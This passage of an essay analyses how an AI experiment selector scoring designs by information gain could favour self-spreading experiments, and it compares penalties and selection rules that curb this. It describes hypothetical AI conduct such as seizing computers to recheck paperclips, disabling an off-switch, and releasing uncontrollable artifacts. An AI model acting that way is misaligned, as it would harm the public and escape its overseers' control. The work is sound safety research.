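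The researcher reported taking care not to disrupt the devices. But their owners had not agreed to take part, and breaking into the devices was illegal in many countries. The published data also included details of exposed machines, which could help attackers as well as defenders.

The census was not needed to estimate only the total number of addresses that replied. It covered a numbering system with about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and roughly 9.8% of them replied. One computer could have sent the same message to 10,000 randomly chosen addresses in an afternoon. That sample would have estimated the share that replied with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, or about 13 million addresses in the total.

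The census also aimed to map every address, which requires much more information. If addresses replied independently of one another, finding out which ones replied could provide up to about 2 billion bits, and a sample of 10,000 addresses would provide almost none of that information. A selector would be right to value billions of observations here, but it would not need thousands of hijacked devices to make them. In 2013, researchers at the University of Michigan released ZMap, a program that could contact every address in under 45 minutes from a single computer with a fast connection.

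## What different selection rules do when gains level off

The ceiling limits scores, but a selector also needs a rule for choosing a design based on them. The unlabeled sack of seed is a good test of such rules because a small trial already provides almost all the available information. The sack holds one of two equally likely strains, whose average heights are one standard deviation apart. Measuring 100 plants on a greenhouse bench provides 0.999999 bits. Suppose the only other design is to release the grass and measure a billion of its descendants, which would provide about a millionth of a bit more.

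### Picking the highest score

A selector with a *maximizing rule* picks the design with the highest score. If the score is only expected information gain, the selector picks the release despite the ceiling, because the score can keep increasing all the way up to it. The rule uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of a millionth of a bit counts as much as half a bit.

With 300 plants, the shortfall from 1 bit would be too small for standard double-precision arithmetic to represent. The two designs would tie, and the choice between them might depend on something arbitrary, such as their order in the list.

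The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the same problem with an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, the AI can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it could recount them, inspect each one again, and build more computers to check its own reasoning. Each step would make success slightly more probable, and the goal includes no penalty for using resources. Bostrom adds that a looser target, anywhere between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips, has the same flaw. In the terms used here, whether the AI has made a million paperclips is a yes/no question with far less than one bit of uncertainty left, and the AI keeps using resources to reduce that uncertainty.

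One objection is that a maximizer with so little to gain should also be very cautious. Seizing the world's computers might fail one time in a thousand, and an AI already 99.9999% sure of its paperclips would be foolish to try. Likewise, if releasing the sack of seed had even a two-in-a-million chance of ruining the data, it would score lower than the greenhouse bench.

This is an advantage of bounded scores, but only if the release replaces the bench study. The selector could instead propose measuring 100 plants on the bench, storing the results, and then releasing the grass. If the release failed, the company would still have its 0.999999 bits, so the combined design would score at least as high as the bench study alone. The objection also covers only risks to the score, so a release that ruined every pasture in the region would lose no points as long as the records survived.

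Counting only data recorded by the end of the season would remove some of the incentive, because plants that sprouted later would add nothing to the score. But the selector could still choose a fast-spreading design, and the grass would keep spreading after the season ended.

People rarely count the same paperclips ten times, mostly because they have other things to do, but nothing makes a selector stop repeating an observation unless its designer includes a penalty for observations in the score.

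### A price per observation

The simplest cost is a *price per observation*, an amount in bits that the selector subtracts for each observation or copy. If G(n) is the expected gain from n observations and c is the price, then

score = G(n) − c × n

If a company pays $2 to grow and measure each plant and would pay $20,000 for one bit of information, a plant must add at least 0.0001 bits to be worth measuring. When each observation adds less information than the one before, the best sample size is reached when the next plant would add less than that amount.

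*Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (Cheng and Huan, 2025) gives a small example in which a researcher can measure an unknown quantity up to four times. The first measurement provides 3.2 bits of information, and the next three add 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21. With no penalty for measuring, the best plan uses all four measurements. With a penalty of 0.36 bits per measurement, it stops after two, and with a penalty of 0.72 bits, it stops after one.

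For the sack of seed, the remaining uncertainty after n plants is roughly e^(−n/8) bits, so one more plant adds about ⅛ e^(−n/8). Setting this equal to the price gives

best n ≈ 8 ln(1/(8c))

This is 57 plants at a price of 0.0001 bits and 131 at a price of 0.00000001. Cutting the price by a factor of 10,000 only slightly more than doubles the trial. (The approximation leaves out the factor that makes uncertainty fall slightly faster than exponentially. With that factor, the best sizes are about 51 and 122.)

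For the average height of a new strain, where the gain is ½ log₂(n + 1), the nth plant adds about 0.72/n bits. The best size is therefore

best n ≈ 0.72/c

or about 7,200 plants at the higher price and 72 million at the lower one. The size is inversely proportional to the price, so the total charge for the trial comes to about 0.72 bits whatever the price.

| Price per plant | Which of two strains | Average height | Is one plant in a million poisonous? |
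|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 bits | 51 plants | 7,200 plants | none |
| 0.000001 bits | 86 plants | 720,000 plants | none |
| 0.00000001 bits | 122 plants | 72 million plants | 6.1 million plants |

For the two strains, the designer could choose almost any penalty per plant. The greenhouse bench beats the release at any penalty above about 10⁻¹⁵ bits, and even at that penalty the best trial would have only about 250 plants. For the average height, a penalty ten times too low leads to a trial ten times too large. At 10⁻⁸ bits per plant, a release that produced 72 million measured plants would score 12.3 bits after the penalty, against 6.6 for ten thousand plants behind a fence.

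In the poison column, the first plant tested adds only half a millionth of a bit, so a selector that required a higher minimum gain per observation would not test a single plant. Lowering the minimum enough to allow the poison search would also allow enormous trials of average height, unless the hypothesis set distinguished heights only to a useful precision. One minimum for all questions is therefore likely to be wrong for some of them.

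If the company measures plants one at a time, it can stop as soon as the answer is clear. When the price is very low, it would need on average about a quarter of the plants it would need if it fixed the number in advance. *Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop* (2014) describes tests of this kind for any finite list of hypotheses, with a separate cost for each type of experiment. The researcher continues until the evidence passes a threshold, then chooses the most likely hypothesis.

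A fixed threshold on the score itself is less reliable. Cheng and Huan show three simulated runs with the same cutoff. One stopped after a single experiment and missed better results, another never reached the cutoff and continued past its best point, and the third stopped near its best point by luck. They prove that the researcher should stop exactly when the value of stopping now is at least the expected value of continuing.

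All of these stopping rules assume that the researcher can end the experiment. Once a grass is seeding itself along the roads, the company can stop measuring it but can no longer control how many plants there are.

### Copies that cost the experimenter nothing

Diminishing returns normally limit the size of an experiment because each new observation adds less than the one before but costs about as much. An artifact that spreads on its own removes much of that cost. If the company grew 20 plants at $2 each and their number then doubled every year for 25 years, there would be about 670 million plants, and the company would still have spent only $40 on growing them.

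If a selector subtracts only what the company spends, its price per observation falls towards zero as the copies multiply. At a price of zero, there is no best size and the selector compares gains alone, so a rule that subtracts costs would pick the release for the same reason a maximizing rule does. I think this is the main weakness of appealing to diminishing returns, because they give a selector a reason to stop only if the cost per observation doesn't also fall.

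The one remaining cost for the grass is sending someone to measure each plant. A questionnaire that people pass on to their friends and return themselves avoids most of this cost too, as does a program that sends back its own reports. The 2012 internet census came close to this because the owners of the hijacked devices unknowingly supplied hardware, electricity and network connections.

Other people were paying the costs, as in 1988, when each site that Morris's program reached had to pay for its own clean-up. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an *externality*, and predict that people who don't bear the risks of an activity will take more risk than is good for society.

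In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) apply this to laboratory work that could start an epidemic. They observe that grant reviewers mainly count direct financial costs. In 2007, poorly maintained drains led to an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in England. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent. Governments paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business, and shoppers faced higher food prices.

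They propose estimating the expected harm to the public, converting it into money, and adding it to the cost of the grant. An insurer or a central body could set the amount. Reviewers would then weigh a proposal's scientific merit against its full cost, without having to put a number on the merit. A selector has a number for the benefit but none for the harm, and the same remedy would work there. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, likewise argues that the cost of an experiment should include safety and environmental risk as well as money.

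Farquhar and colleagues point out that neither a university nor its insurer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the law might have to cap their liability. But a cap encourages excessive risk, because the people taking the risk pay nothing for damage above it. A cap on a selector's charges would have the same effect, because once a design reached the maximum, further copies would again carry no charge.

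### Charging for effects on the world

The penalty disappears unless the selector applies it to every copy that an experiment is expected to cause, including copies made by other copies and copies that nobody measures.

In the earlier example, a single escaped seed leads to about 20 plants if each plant leaves an average of 0.95 new ones, and the selector should apply a penalty for all of them. If each plant leaves an average of 1.05, the seed has about a 9% chance of founding a lasting population, which could reach a trillion plants in a region of 1,000 square kilometers. Even with a penalty of 0.00000001 bits per plant, the expected penalty for one seed would then be about 900 bits, while the answer to a yes/no question provides at most 1 bit of information.

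The same penalty applies to leaks. A fenced trial with a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting such a seed escape would incur a penalty of 0.9 bits, nearly as much information as it could provide about the sack. This would favor a better fence, a shorter trial or a sterile strain.

A count of copies is a crude measure of harm, since a thousand plants in a field matter less than ten in a nature reserve. AI safety researchers have looked for more general penalties, usually called *side-effect penalties*, for changes an agent makes to the world that its task did not require. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) divides the design of a penalty into choosing a baseline to compare the world with and choosing a measure of how far the world has moved from it.

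*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews the baselines. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, the agent has an incentive to prevent other people from changing anything. If it is the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, the agent may try to undo its past effects, even when undoing them does more harm. Comparing an action's results with those of doing nothing from now on avoids both problems, although doing nothing can itself be dangerous, as when a self-driving car is entering a bend. This last baseline, which here means the region as it would be without the trial, seems natural for a selector choosing between trials that nobody has started.

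The measure of change has to reflect the size of the effect. One early measure depended only on whether the agent could return the world to its baseline. Naiff and Goel point out that this treats all irreversible actions the same. Once a single seed had escaped beyond recovery, covering the whole region with grass would add no further penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* avoids this by comparing how easily the agent could reach many different states with and without its action, so that closing off more possibilities brings a larger penalty.

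The penalty must also cover delayed effects, since a spreading artifact does little in its first season. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) uses the example of an agent that will shut down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. Comparing disabling the switch now with waiting one step gives a penalty of only 1, because the agent could still disable the switch after waiting. A comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the future, or 100 if γ is 0.99. The proposed correction is to simulate several steps of inaction after each option and then compare the results. If twenty plants doubled in number every year, a one-year simulation would show 40 plants and a ten-year simulation about 20,000.

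Who makes the copies can matter too. Some penalties measure changes in what the agent itself can do. According to Naiff and Goel, an agent could avoid a penalty for gaining power by building other agents, because their actions would not count as its own. Similarly, a selector that penalized only plants the company had sown would miss nearly all the plants a release produced. The penalty has to depend on how many plants exist, regardless of where they came from.

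A later proposal, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), prices an agent's action if it would alter a listed part of the outside world, such as a financial ledger or a production system, and the agent could not freely and immediately reverse the change. Internal reasoning is free. Under this rule, a selector could simulate a billion plants at no charge but would be charged for growing them, which seems right. However, altering a roadside that nobody had put on the list would also be free.

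*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the penalty's weight during operation, instead of fixing it in advance, and guarantees a limit on the rate of violations. This would help a designer who does not know what weight to set. But the limit still permits some violations, and even one release of a self-sustaining grass could be too many. For such designs, I would rather start with a weight that is much too high and lower it until the selector proposes useful trials.

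### Sampling in proportion to gain

A selector could draw a design at random, with better designs more likely, instead of always picking the best one. The experiment generator proposed by Bengio and colleagues would work this way. Suppose the chance of drawing a design is proportional to its expected gain, and the only two designs are a contained trial with an expected gain of 0.99 bits and a release with an expected gain of 1.00 bits. The selector would draw the contained trial 49.7% of the time and the release 50.3%.

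When scores are so close, the outcome depends mostly on how many designs of each kind are on the list. If the list had ten contained trials and 990 variants of the release, the selector would draw a release 99% of the time, compared with about 1% if those numbers were reversed.

These numbers can depend on how the software describes an experiment. Suppose it can propose a trial of the sack with any whole number of plants from one to a billion, each equally represented. Nearly all of these trials score close to 1 bit, so the selector would draw one with more than a million plants about 99.9% of the time. If the software could propose only powers of ten, from ten to a billion, about 80% of the trials drawn would still use more than 100 plants, but only about a third would use more than a million.

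Making the selector more sensitive to scores does not help. If the chance of drawing a design were proportional to the 100th power of its gain, the selector would be 2.7 times as likely to draw the release as the 0.99-bit trial, and about 170 times as likely to draw it as a trial of twenty plants, which provides 0.95 bits. As the power increases, the selector behaves more like a maximizer. Lowering the power makes the number of designs matter more again.

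Another common way of sampling is the *Boltzmann rule*, which chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected utility (*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an example with three outcomes, split into a group of one and a group of two. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and in four of them the Boltzmann rule puts most of its probability on the group of two. The paper proves related tendencies for rules that pick the best option, the worst, or any that is good enough.

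That result concerns many possible ways of assigning utilities, and it does not show that spreading designs outnumber contained ones. A generator trained on records of ordinary research would probably propose mostly contained trials, but a designer would have to check this.

A penalty for each plant helps here because it changes the scores themselves. At 0.00000001 bits per plant, the release of a billion plants scores about −9 bits, while the greenhouse bench's score drops by only a millionth of a bit. If the selector never draws designs with negative scores, the number of variants of that release on the list no longer affects the choice.

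### The smallest trial that is good enough

A designer who finds it hard to decide how much each observation should count against a design could instead use a *smallest-sufficient rule*, which selects the smallest design that reaches 95% of the attainable gain. For the sack of seed, this means about 20 plants. Larger designs can gain up to another twentieth of a bit, but that doesn't count under this rule.

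The rule selects the smallest such design. This matters because a rule that accepts any design above 95% would also accept the release. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* discusses this problem for agents that stop looking once an option is good enough, such as one that is satisfied when it is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips. Such an agent might easily reach its target by turning itself into a maximizer. One reader points out in the comments that the agent could also build a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself. The machine would meet the target and then keep going.

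The selector may be able to apply the 95% rule without scoring every design exactly. In *Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design with Variable Cost Structure*, Zheng, Hayden and colleagues (2020) calculate a lower and an upper bound on each design's gain and spend more computing time only where it would help. They stop when one design's lower bound reaches a set fraction of the highest upper bound among the others. Their method saves only computing time and does not look for small designs. But the ceiling could serve as the upper bound for every design about the sack. Once the selector had shown that twenty plants provide at least 0.95 bits, it would not need to consider the release.

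This works only if a trial can reach 95% of the ceiling. If the plants' errors had a correlation of 0.1, the gain about the sack would level off at 0.79 bits. No trial of that kind would qualify, so a selector that kept trying larger ones would never find one.

The designer could instead set the threshold at 95% of the gain from the best design on the list, but then adding a release to the list can change which trial is sufficient. For the average height, if the largest design is a fenced trial of 10,000 plants, the smallest sufficient trial has about 6,300. Adding a release with a billion measured plants raises the attainable gain from 6.6 bits to 15, and the smallest sufficient trial then has about 355 million plants, far too many for the fence. For the one-in-a-million poison, even a threshold based on the ceiling leads to a trial of 4.4 million plants.

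The rule can also fail if "smallest" is defined badly. Suppose the selector counts only the plants that the company sows. Five seeds that would spread into a thousand measurable plants would then count as a trial of five, and the rule would prefer them to a trial of twenty plants on a bench. To prevent this, size has to mean the number of copies the experiment is expected to cause, which is also the quantity that a penalty has to apply to.

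Combining several questions into one hypothesis set makes the 95% rule harder to predict. Suppose a set contains 25 unrelated yes/no questions, each with one bit of uncertainty. A contained trial can answer 24 of them, but only a release can answer the last. The contained trial provides 96% of the attainable gain, so the selector picks it and leaves one question unanswered. If the set had ten questions and the contained trial answered nine, it would provide 90% of the gain, and the selector would pick the release.

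## When the question is too open-ended for the ceiling to matter

A selector that worked for the seed company for years would face far more than ten questions at a time. Suppose its hypothesis set contains 1,000 independent yes/no questions about how the new grass affects the region, such as whether it shelters beetles or holds the soil on slopes. Yes and no are equally likely for each question, so the ceiling is 1,000 bits. A decisive bench test would answer one question, which provides 1 bit. Releasing the grass and surveying the results might provide only 0.01 bits about each question, but that adds up to 10 bits, so the release scores ten times as high as the bench test.

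The bench test would give the company one answer, while the release would only raise its confidence in each answer from 50% to about 56%, a gain of 0.01 bits per question. Whether that is useful depends on what the company does next, which the score in bits doesn't take into account. If the company had to guess all 1,000 answers, it would on average get about 559 correct after the release and 500.5 after the bench test. If it acted only on answers it was 90% sure of, the release would not help.

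The information gain from the release is also far from leveling off. As long as the evidence about each question is weak, doubling the number of plants nearly doubles the gain, from 10 bits to almost 20. A fenced trial could provide as much information if it bore on all 1,000 questions and had enough plants, so the selector should compare the release with a broad fenced trial as well as a narrow one.

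Suppose instead that the questions differ in difficulty. The easiest takes ten plants to settle, the hardest takes ten billion, and the rest are spread evenly over the nine factors of ten in between. Each tenfold increase in the size of the trial then settles about 111 more questions, until all of them are settled. A trial of 10,000 plants yields about 333 bits.

### Models with no fixed number of parameters

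Hard questions can outnumber easy ones when the unknown is a curve or a map instead of a single number. Suppose the company wants to know the average height of its grass at every level of soil moisture. A small trial shows the broad shape of the curve, and a larger one shows smaller bends. A curve can have many more small bends than large ones.

To put numbers on this, suppose individual heights have a standard deviation of 2 cm, as before, and the company already knows the average in the driest soil. As the soil gets wetter, it expects the average to wander up and down like a random walk, ending up typically 2 cm away from where it started. If the company spreads n plants evenly over the range,

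expected gain ≈ 0.72√n − 0.5

| Plants measured | Expected gain about one average height | Expected gain about the whole curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 bits | 6.7 bits |
| 10,000 | 6.6 bits | 72 bits |
| 1 million | 10 bits | 721 bits |
| 1 billion | 15 bits | 22,800 bits |

Returns still diminish, since the nth plant adds about 0.36/√n bits. But using a hundred times as many plants multiplies the total gain by ten, whereas under the logarithmic formula for a single number it would add only 3.3 bits. If a plant must add at least 0.0001 bits to be worth including, the best trial for estimating the curve would have 13 million plants, compared with 7,200 for estimating one average height.

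*Predictability, complexity and learning*, by Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, sorts learning problems by how much information past observations give about future ones. As observations accumulate, this amount can stay finite, grow logarithmically or grow as a fractional power of their number. If the observations are independent given the hypothesis, past ones carry information about future ones only through the hypothesis, so the information they give about an endless future equals the information gained about the hypothesis. The sack of seed is a finite case, and a single average height is a logarithmic one. Power-law growth occurs in models with infinitely many parameters, such as curves constrained only in how smooth they must be. Haussler and Opper, whose 1996 paper linked Clarke and Barron's formula to expected gain, derive such growth rates by counting how many hypotheses a researcher could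 tell apart at each level of precision.

Power laws also appear outside mathematics. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* reports a power law in Claude Shannon's experiment on how well people predict English text, and in later analyses of large collections of writing. *Information theory and learning* suggests that the power-law class may be crucial in real-world learning. If so, a selector that models a whole ecosystem will more often face the case in the right-hand column of the table than the one in the middle column.

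With infinitely many parameters and no smoothness, the average height at each moisture level would have nothing to do with the height at neighboring levels, so a plant measured at one level would reveal nothing about plants at any other. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* concludes that the information about the future should then fall to zero. Yet the information gained about the hypotheses would be larger than ever. With the same 2 cm of uncertainty at every level, each plant grown at a new level would provide half a bit, for as long as the company could find new levels to measure.

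### An agent that wants to know everything

The broadest hypothesis set in the literature contains every world that a computer could simulate. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent whose only goal is to gather information about which of these worlds it is in. The agent doesn't count noise as information, and it learns to predict the consequences of actions, even those it never takes.

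Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, assign each world a prior probability of 2^−K, where K is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. A 10-bit world has a probability of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit world about one in a million. Bengio and colleagues want a similar prior for the Scientist AI, in which a theory's probability falls exponentially with the length of its description and descriptions can be any length.

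Although the probabilities shrink so fast, this prior has infinite entropy. If p = 2^−K, the entropy term −p log₂ p equals K × 2^−K, so the entropy is the average length of a theory drawn from the prior. That average can be infinite even if every theory is finite. For example, if all the theories L bits long had a combined probability proportional to 1/L², the probabilities would have a finite sum, but the average length would be proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows without limit. The real prior gives long theories an even larger share.

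Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proves the result by contradiction:

1. Suppose the terms K × 2^−K had a finite sum, d. Dividing each term by d would give a new set of probabilities, which a computer could approximate from below.
2. The prior 2^−K is *universal*: for any such set of probabilities, there is a constant c such that no theory gets more than c times its probability under the prior.
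3. So K × 2^−K / d could never exceed c × 2^−K, which means that K could never exceed c × d.
4. But only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so an infinite list of theories must include some with a larger K.

Limiting the programs' running time does not help, since *Entropy Measures vs. Algorithmic Information* (2009) proves that the entropy is infinite in that case too.

When the ceiling is infinite, the size of the record still limits the expected gain from each experiment, but the total over many experiments has no limit. For an agent that plans over an endless future, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns that the expected gain may not converge unless the agent discounts the future or has a prior with finite entropy. If two plans both had infinite expected gain, the agent could not rank them.

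A simple repair is to use 2^−K(1+ε) instead, with ε above zero, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) do in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. This takes just enough weight from the long theories to make the entropy finite, which theorems about long series of experiments often require. However, the ceiling rises without limit as ε approaches zero, and the theory gives no basis for choosing ε. A designer could also ban theories longer than, say, a megabyte, but the ceiling might then be as high as 8 million bits, which would not discourage a release.

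### Traps that the agent can foresee

Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent caught in one can no longer gain the information available elsewhere.

Releasing a self-seeding grass can't be undone, but it doesn't count as a trap here, because the company could still measure whatever it liked afterwards. The result is about preserving the agent's opportunities to learn, so it doesn't protect the region from harm.

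The protection also depends on the agent knowing where the traps are. An agent will struggle to learn if it does not know beforehand which actions lead to traps, as Aslanides points out in *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates agents of this type. The agent may also be willing to risk falling into a trap. Suppose the company plans trials worth 5 bits in total, and a release would add 1 bit but might get the whole research program shut down. The selector would choose the release whenever it put the chance of a shutdown below 20%.

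In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every computable environment will end up destroyed or incapacitated. Such an agent has to keep trying things in case they turn out to be better, and some of them are traps. The knowledge-seeking agent does not have to meet this guarantee, so the two results do not conflict.

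### Answers that keep changing

Even for a narrow question, observations can keep providing information forever if the answer keeps changing. Suppose the company wants to know the depth of the water table under a valley. The level moves up or down at random each month, with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the company's gauge has an error of the same size.

After a few readings, the company's uncertainty settles into a cycle. Just before each reading it has a standard deviation of 2.54 cm, and the reading reduces this to 1.57 cm. Then the water moves, and by the next month the uncertainty is back at 2.54 cm. Each reading therefore provides

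log₂(2.54/1.57) = 0.69 bits

about the current level. That is 8.3 bits a year, every year. After a decade the company will have gained 83 bits and will know the current level no better than it did after the first year.

The ceiling still holds for any question with a fixed answer, but the company has a new question every month. Within each month, returns diminish as usual: a hundred gauges with independent errors would provide 3.3 bits, and ten thousand would provide 6.6. But the extra 3.3 bits a month add up to 40 bits a year, so a selector that sums its gains over a long period could favor the larger network even if one month's advantage would not justify the cost. The incentive to add gauges is even stronger if the company cares about many valleys whose water levels move independently. One gauge in each of 1,000 valleys would provide 694 bits a month, and gauges that installed copies of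 themselves would be a quick way to cover all the valleys.

Some artifacts would produce the changes themselves. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, define *open-ended* AI as a system that continually produces things that are both novel and learnable to an observer. Its products are novel if an observer who stopped learning would find some later ones harder to predict, and learnable if seeing more of the earlier ones helps with predicting later ones, which excludes static on a screen. An observer of such a system would never run out of things to learn. Sheth and colleagues argue that the same novelty makes it hard to foresee whether future products will be safe. A selector rewarded for predicting a released system of this kind would therefore have an unlimited incentive to keep it running and little idea of the consequences.

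### Whether short theories need little data

Bengio and colleagues are more optimistic about how much data a broad model needs. They expect relatively simple scientific principles to explain much of what the Scientist AI observes. Once it has found those principles, it can train on data simulated from its own theories, which should reduce how much real-world data it needs. On this view, the amount of data needed depends on the length of the leading theories rather than the size of the hypothesis set.

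*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* supports this mathematically. It shows that the universal mixture of all theories gives any data at least 2^−K times the probability that the true theory gives them, where K is the true theory's length in bits. Taking logarithms shows that if the true theory is 500 bits long, all the observations anyone ever makes will provide at most 500 bits on average about which theory is true. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites a similar result that, when predicting a binary sequence that follows a fixed computable rule, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the rule's length.

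The amount to learn is finite in every world the agent might be in, even though the average over all the worlds is infinite. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) shows that the entropy of a computable prior with finite entropy equals the average description length of a theory to within a constant, so the ceiling for such a prior is roughly that average length.

Because it is uncertain which theory is true, the selector scores a release by averaging over its theories, and long theories that predict there is a lot to learn raise that average. Bengio and colleagues' view fits best once the data have concentrated the posterior on a few short theories.

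A theory may also need to be long even when its laws are short. The principles of ecology might fit in a textbook, but a theory that predicts how the grass will do in each of 10,000 pastures must also describe the pastures. If each has one relevant feature that is equally likely to be present or absent, describing them takes 10,000 bits, which have to come from observing the pastures because no simulation can supply them.

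A more basic objection is that the length of a theory limits the number of bits there are to learn, but not the number of observations needed to learn them. "One plant in a million is poisonous" and "no plant is poisonous" are both very short theories, yet the company needed about 4.4 million plants to gain 0.95 bits about which is true. The result about wrong predictions still holds but doesn't help much, because a forecaster who always said "harmless" would be wrong only once in a million plants.

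### Scoring only a named quantity

If the hypothesis set is too broad, the designer can leave the model as it is and narrow the score. The selector still reasons with all its theories but earns credit only for information about one quantity, z, that somebody has named:

score = H(z) − average H(z after the experiment)

The ceiling is now the entropy of z. If z is the answer to a yes/no question, the score can't exceed 1 bit, even if the prior over theories has infinite entropy.

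This reverses the ranking in the opening example. If the company names the question that the bench test answers, the bench test provides 1 bit and the release 0.01. It also greatly reduces the number of bits available in the curve example. Suppose the company sells only to farms in the middle of the moisture range and names the average height there. Growing every plant at that level would provide 2.8 bits with 100 plants and 14 with a billion, instead of the 22,800 bits available about the whole curve. For the water table, the company could name the level on a particular day a year from now. Twelve monthly readings, the last on that day, would provide 2.2 bits about that level instead of 8.3, and the last reading alone would provide 1.9.

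Machine learning researchers use this idea to decide which examples to label. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) proposes a score called *expected predictive information gain*. The user specifies which cases the model will have to handle, and each example is scored by how much labeling it should reduce uncertainty about a case drawn at random from those. The paper contrasts this with the common method of seeking information about a model's parameters, which can lead to labels that do little to improve the predictions people want. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) makes the same criticism and traces the predictive score back to a 1992 proposal by David MacKay.

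The case for the method is partly mathematical. For classification, *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* shows that maximizing the score is equivalent to minimizing the model's expected error on the specified cases, under a standard measure of error. Researchers have also found the method easy to adapt. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) applies it to estimating how much a treatment helps different people, and *When, Where, How* (2026) applies it to *tabular foundation models*, which are pretrained networks that make predictions from tables of data. *When, Where, How* also notes that the score is zero exactly when no possible label would change the prediction. A selector with this property would assign a score of zero to a billion plants that had no bearing on the company's question. The mathematics carries over to experiments that spread, but none of this work concerns such experiments, so it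 provides no record of safe behavior in them.

Averaging over the specified questions restrains a selector only if the designer specifies few of them. If the company specified all 1,000 questions with equal weight, the release would score 0.01 bits per question and the bench test 0.001, so the selector would still favor the release by a factor of ten. A designer who specified "everything about the region" would gain nothing from averaging.

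The Scientist AI's experiment generator could use this kind of score with a small change. The training targets would come from the same comparison as before, but with an answer to the named question in place of a theory. The Scientist AI is already supposed to give probabilities for answers.

Predictive scores would undervalue some useful experiments. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that they ignore what an experiment reveals about a model's *hyperparameters*, the settings that determine, for instance, how noisy the data are or how sharply a curve can bend. A company that never learned how much its plants vary might plan its later trials badly.

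The larger difficulty is that somebody has to choose the quantity. A company that named only yield would give its selector no reason to test for poison, since finding that the plant was poisonous would not change the yield forecast. If the company named the route the grass would spread by, the selector might choose to release the grass after all. A selector that could choose its own quantities could pick broad ones and gain as many bits as before, so people would have to make that choice themselves for each new question.

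## When the score is only an estimate

A selector can compute expected information gain exactly for a sack that holds one of two strains, but it has to estimate the gain for a whole ecosystem. The ceiling applies to the exact gain under the selector's own model. An estimate can exceed that ceiling, and estimates below it can still rank two designs in the wrong order. If the model is wrong, even an exact calculation can mislead.

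### Nested Monte Carlo

The hard part of Lindley's ratio is its denominator, the probability of a result averaged over every hypothesis. *Nested Monte Carlo* is the traditional way to estimate it. The selector draws a hypothesis h from the prior and simulates a result y as if h were true. It then draws M further hypotheses to compare with h, and uses their average in place of the full one:

estimate = average of log₂ [ p(y | h) / average of p(y | h′) over the M comparisons ]

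If the comparisons miss the hypotheses that predict y well, the denominator is too small and the score too large. In the drought question with twenty plots, each correct 80% of the time, the true gain is 0.994 bits. With one comparison, the estimate averages 12 bits, because half the time the comparison is the wrong answer, which fits the simulated results very badly. With ten comparisons, the average drops to about 1.1 bits, still above the ceiling.

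The error grows with the number of observations. On average, all ten comparisons use the wrong answer in one of every 1,024 simulations, and in a trial of a million plots, each such simulation contributes about 1.2 million bits. The trial would therefore score about 1,170 bits on average, although it can provide at most one bit.

This method is unnecessary for a yes/no question, where the exact average has only two terms. But with 1,000 equally likely answers, a hundred comparisons would leave out the true answer about 90% of the time.

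*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* notes that the estimate is biased for any finite number of comparisons and converges slowly. Cutting the typical error to a tenth takes about a thousand times as much computing, compared with a hundred times for an ordinary average. Newer methods remove the bias, though a single unbiased estimate can exceed the ceiling. Some problems avoid the nesting. Chen, Helin and colleagues (2025) show in *Approximation of differential entropy in Bayesian optimal experimental design* that if the entropy of the noise is known, only the entropy of the record remains to be estimated.

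### Learned estimators

A neural network can learn the missing probabilities once and reuse them for many designs. In their work on estimating information gain, Li and colleagues describe two versions. The score is too high on average when the network approximates how likely each result is, and too low when it approximates the posterior.

For a finite list of answers, the posterior version also respects the ceiling automatically. Its score is

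H(prior) + average of log₂ q(h | y)

where q(h | y) is the probability the network gives to the true hypothesis. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so even a badly trained network cannot produce a score above the prior's entropy.

The direction of the error matters for spreading. Suppose a network has trained mostly on fenced trials and handles the results of a release poorly. The first version would tend to overrate the release and the second to underrate it, so a designer worried about spread should prefer the second. More training on simulated releases would shrink the second version's advantage.

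The estimator that Bengio and colleagues propose for the Scientist AI fits a network directly to simulated log-ratios, so its estimates could be too high or too low. Releases are probably also harder for it to score, because a survey of 1,000 valleys involves many more quantities than a row of pots. Li and colleagues point out that, without some simplifying structure, the number of samples needed to learn a probability density grows exponentially with the number of quantities.

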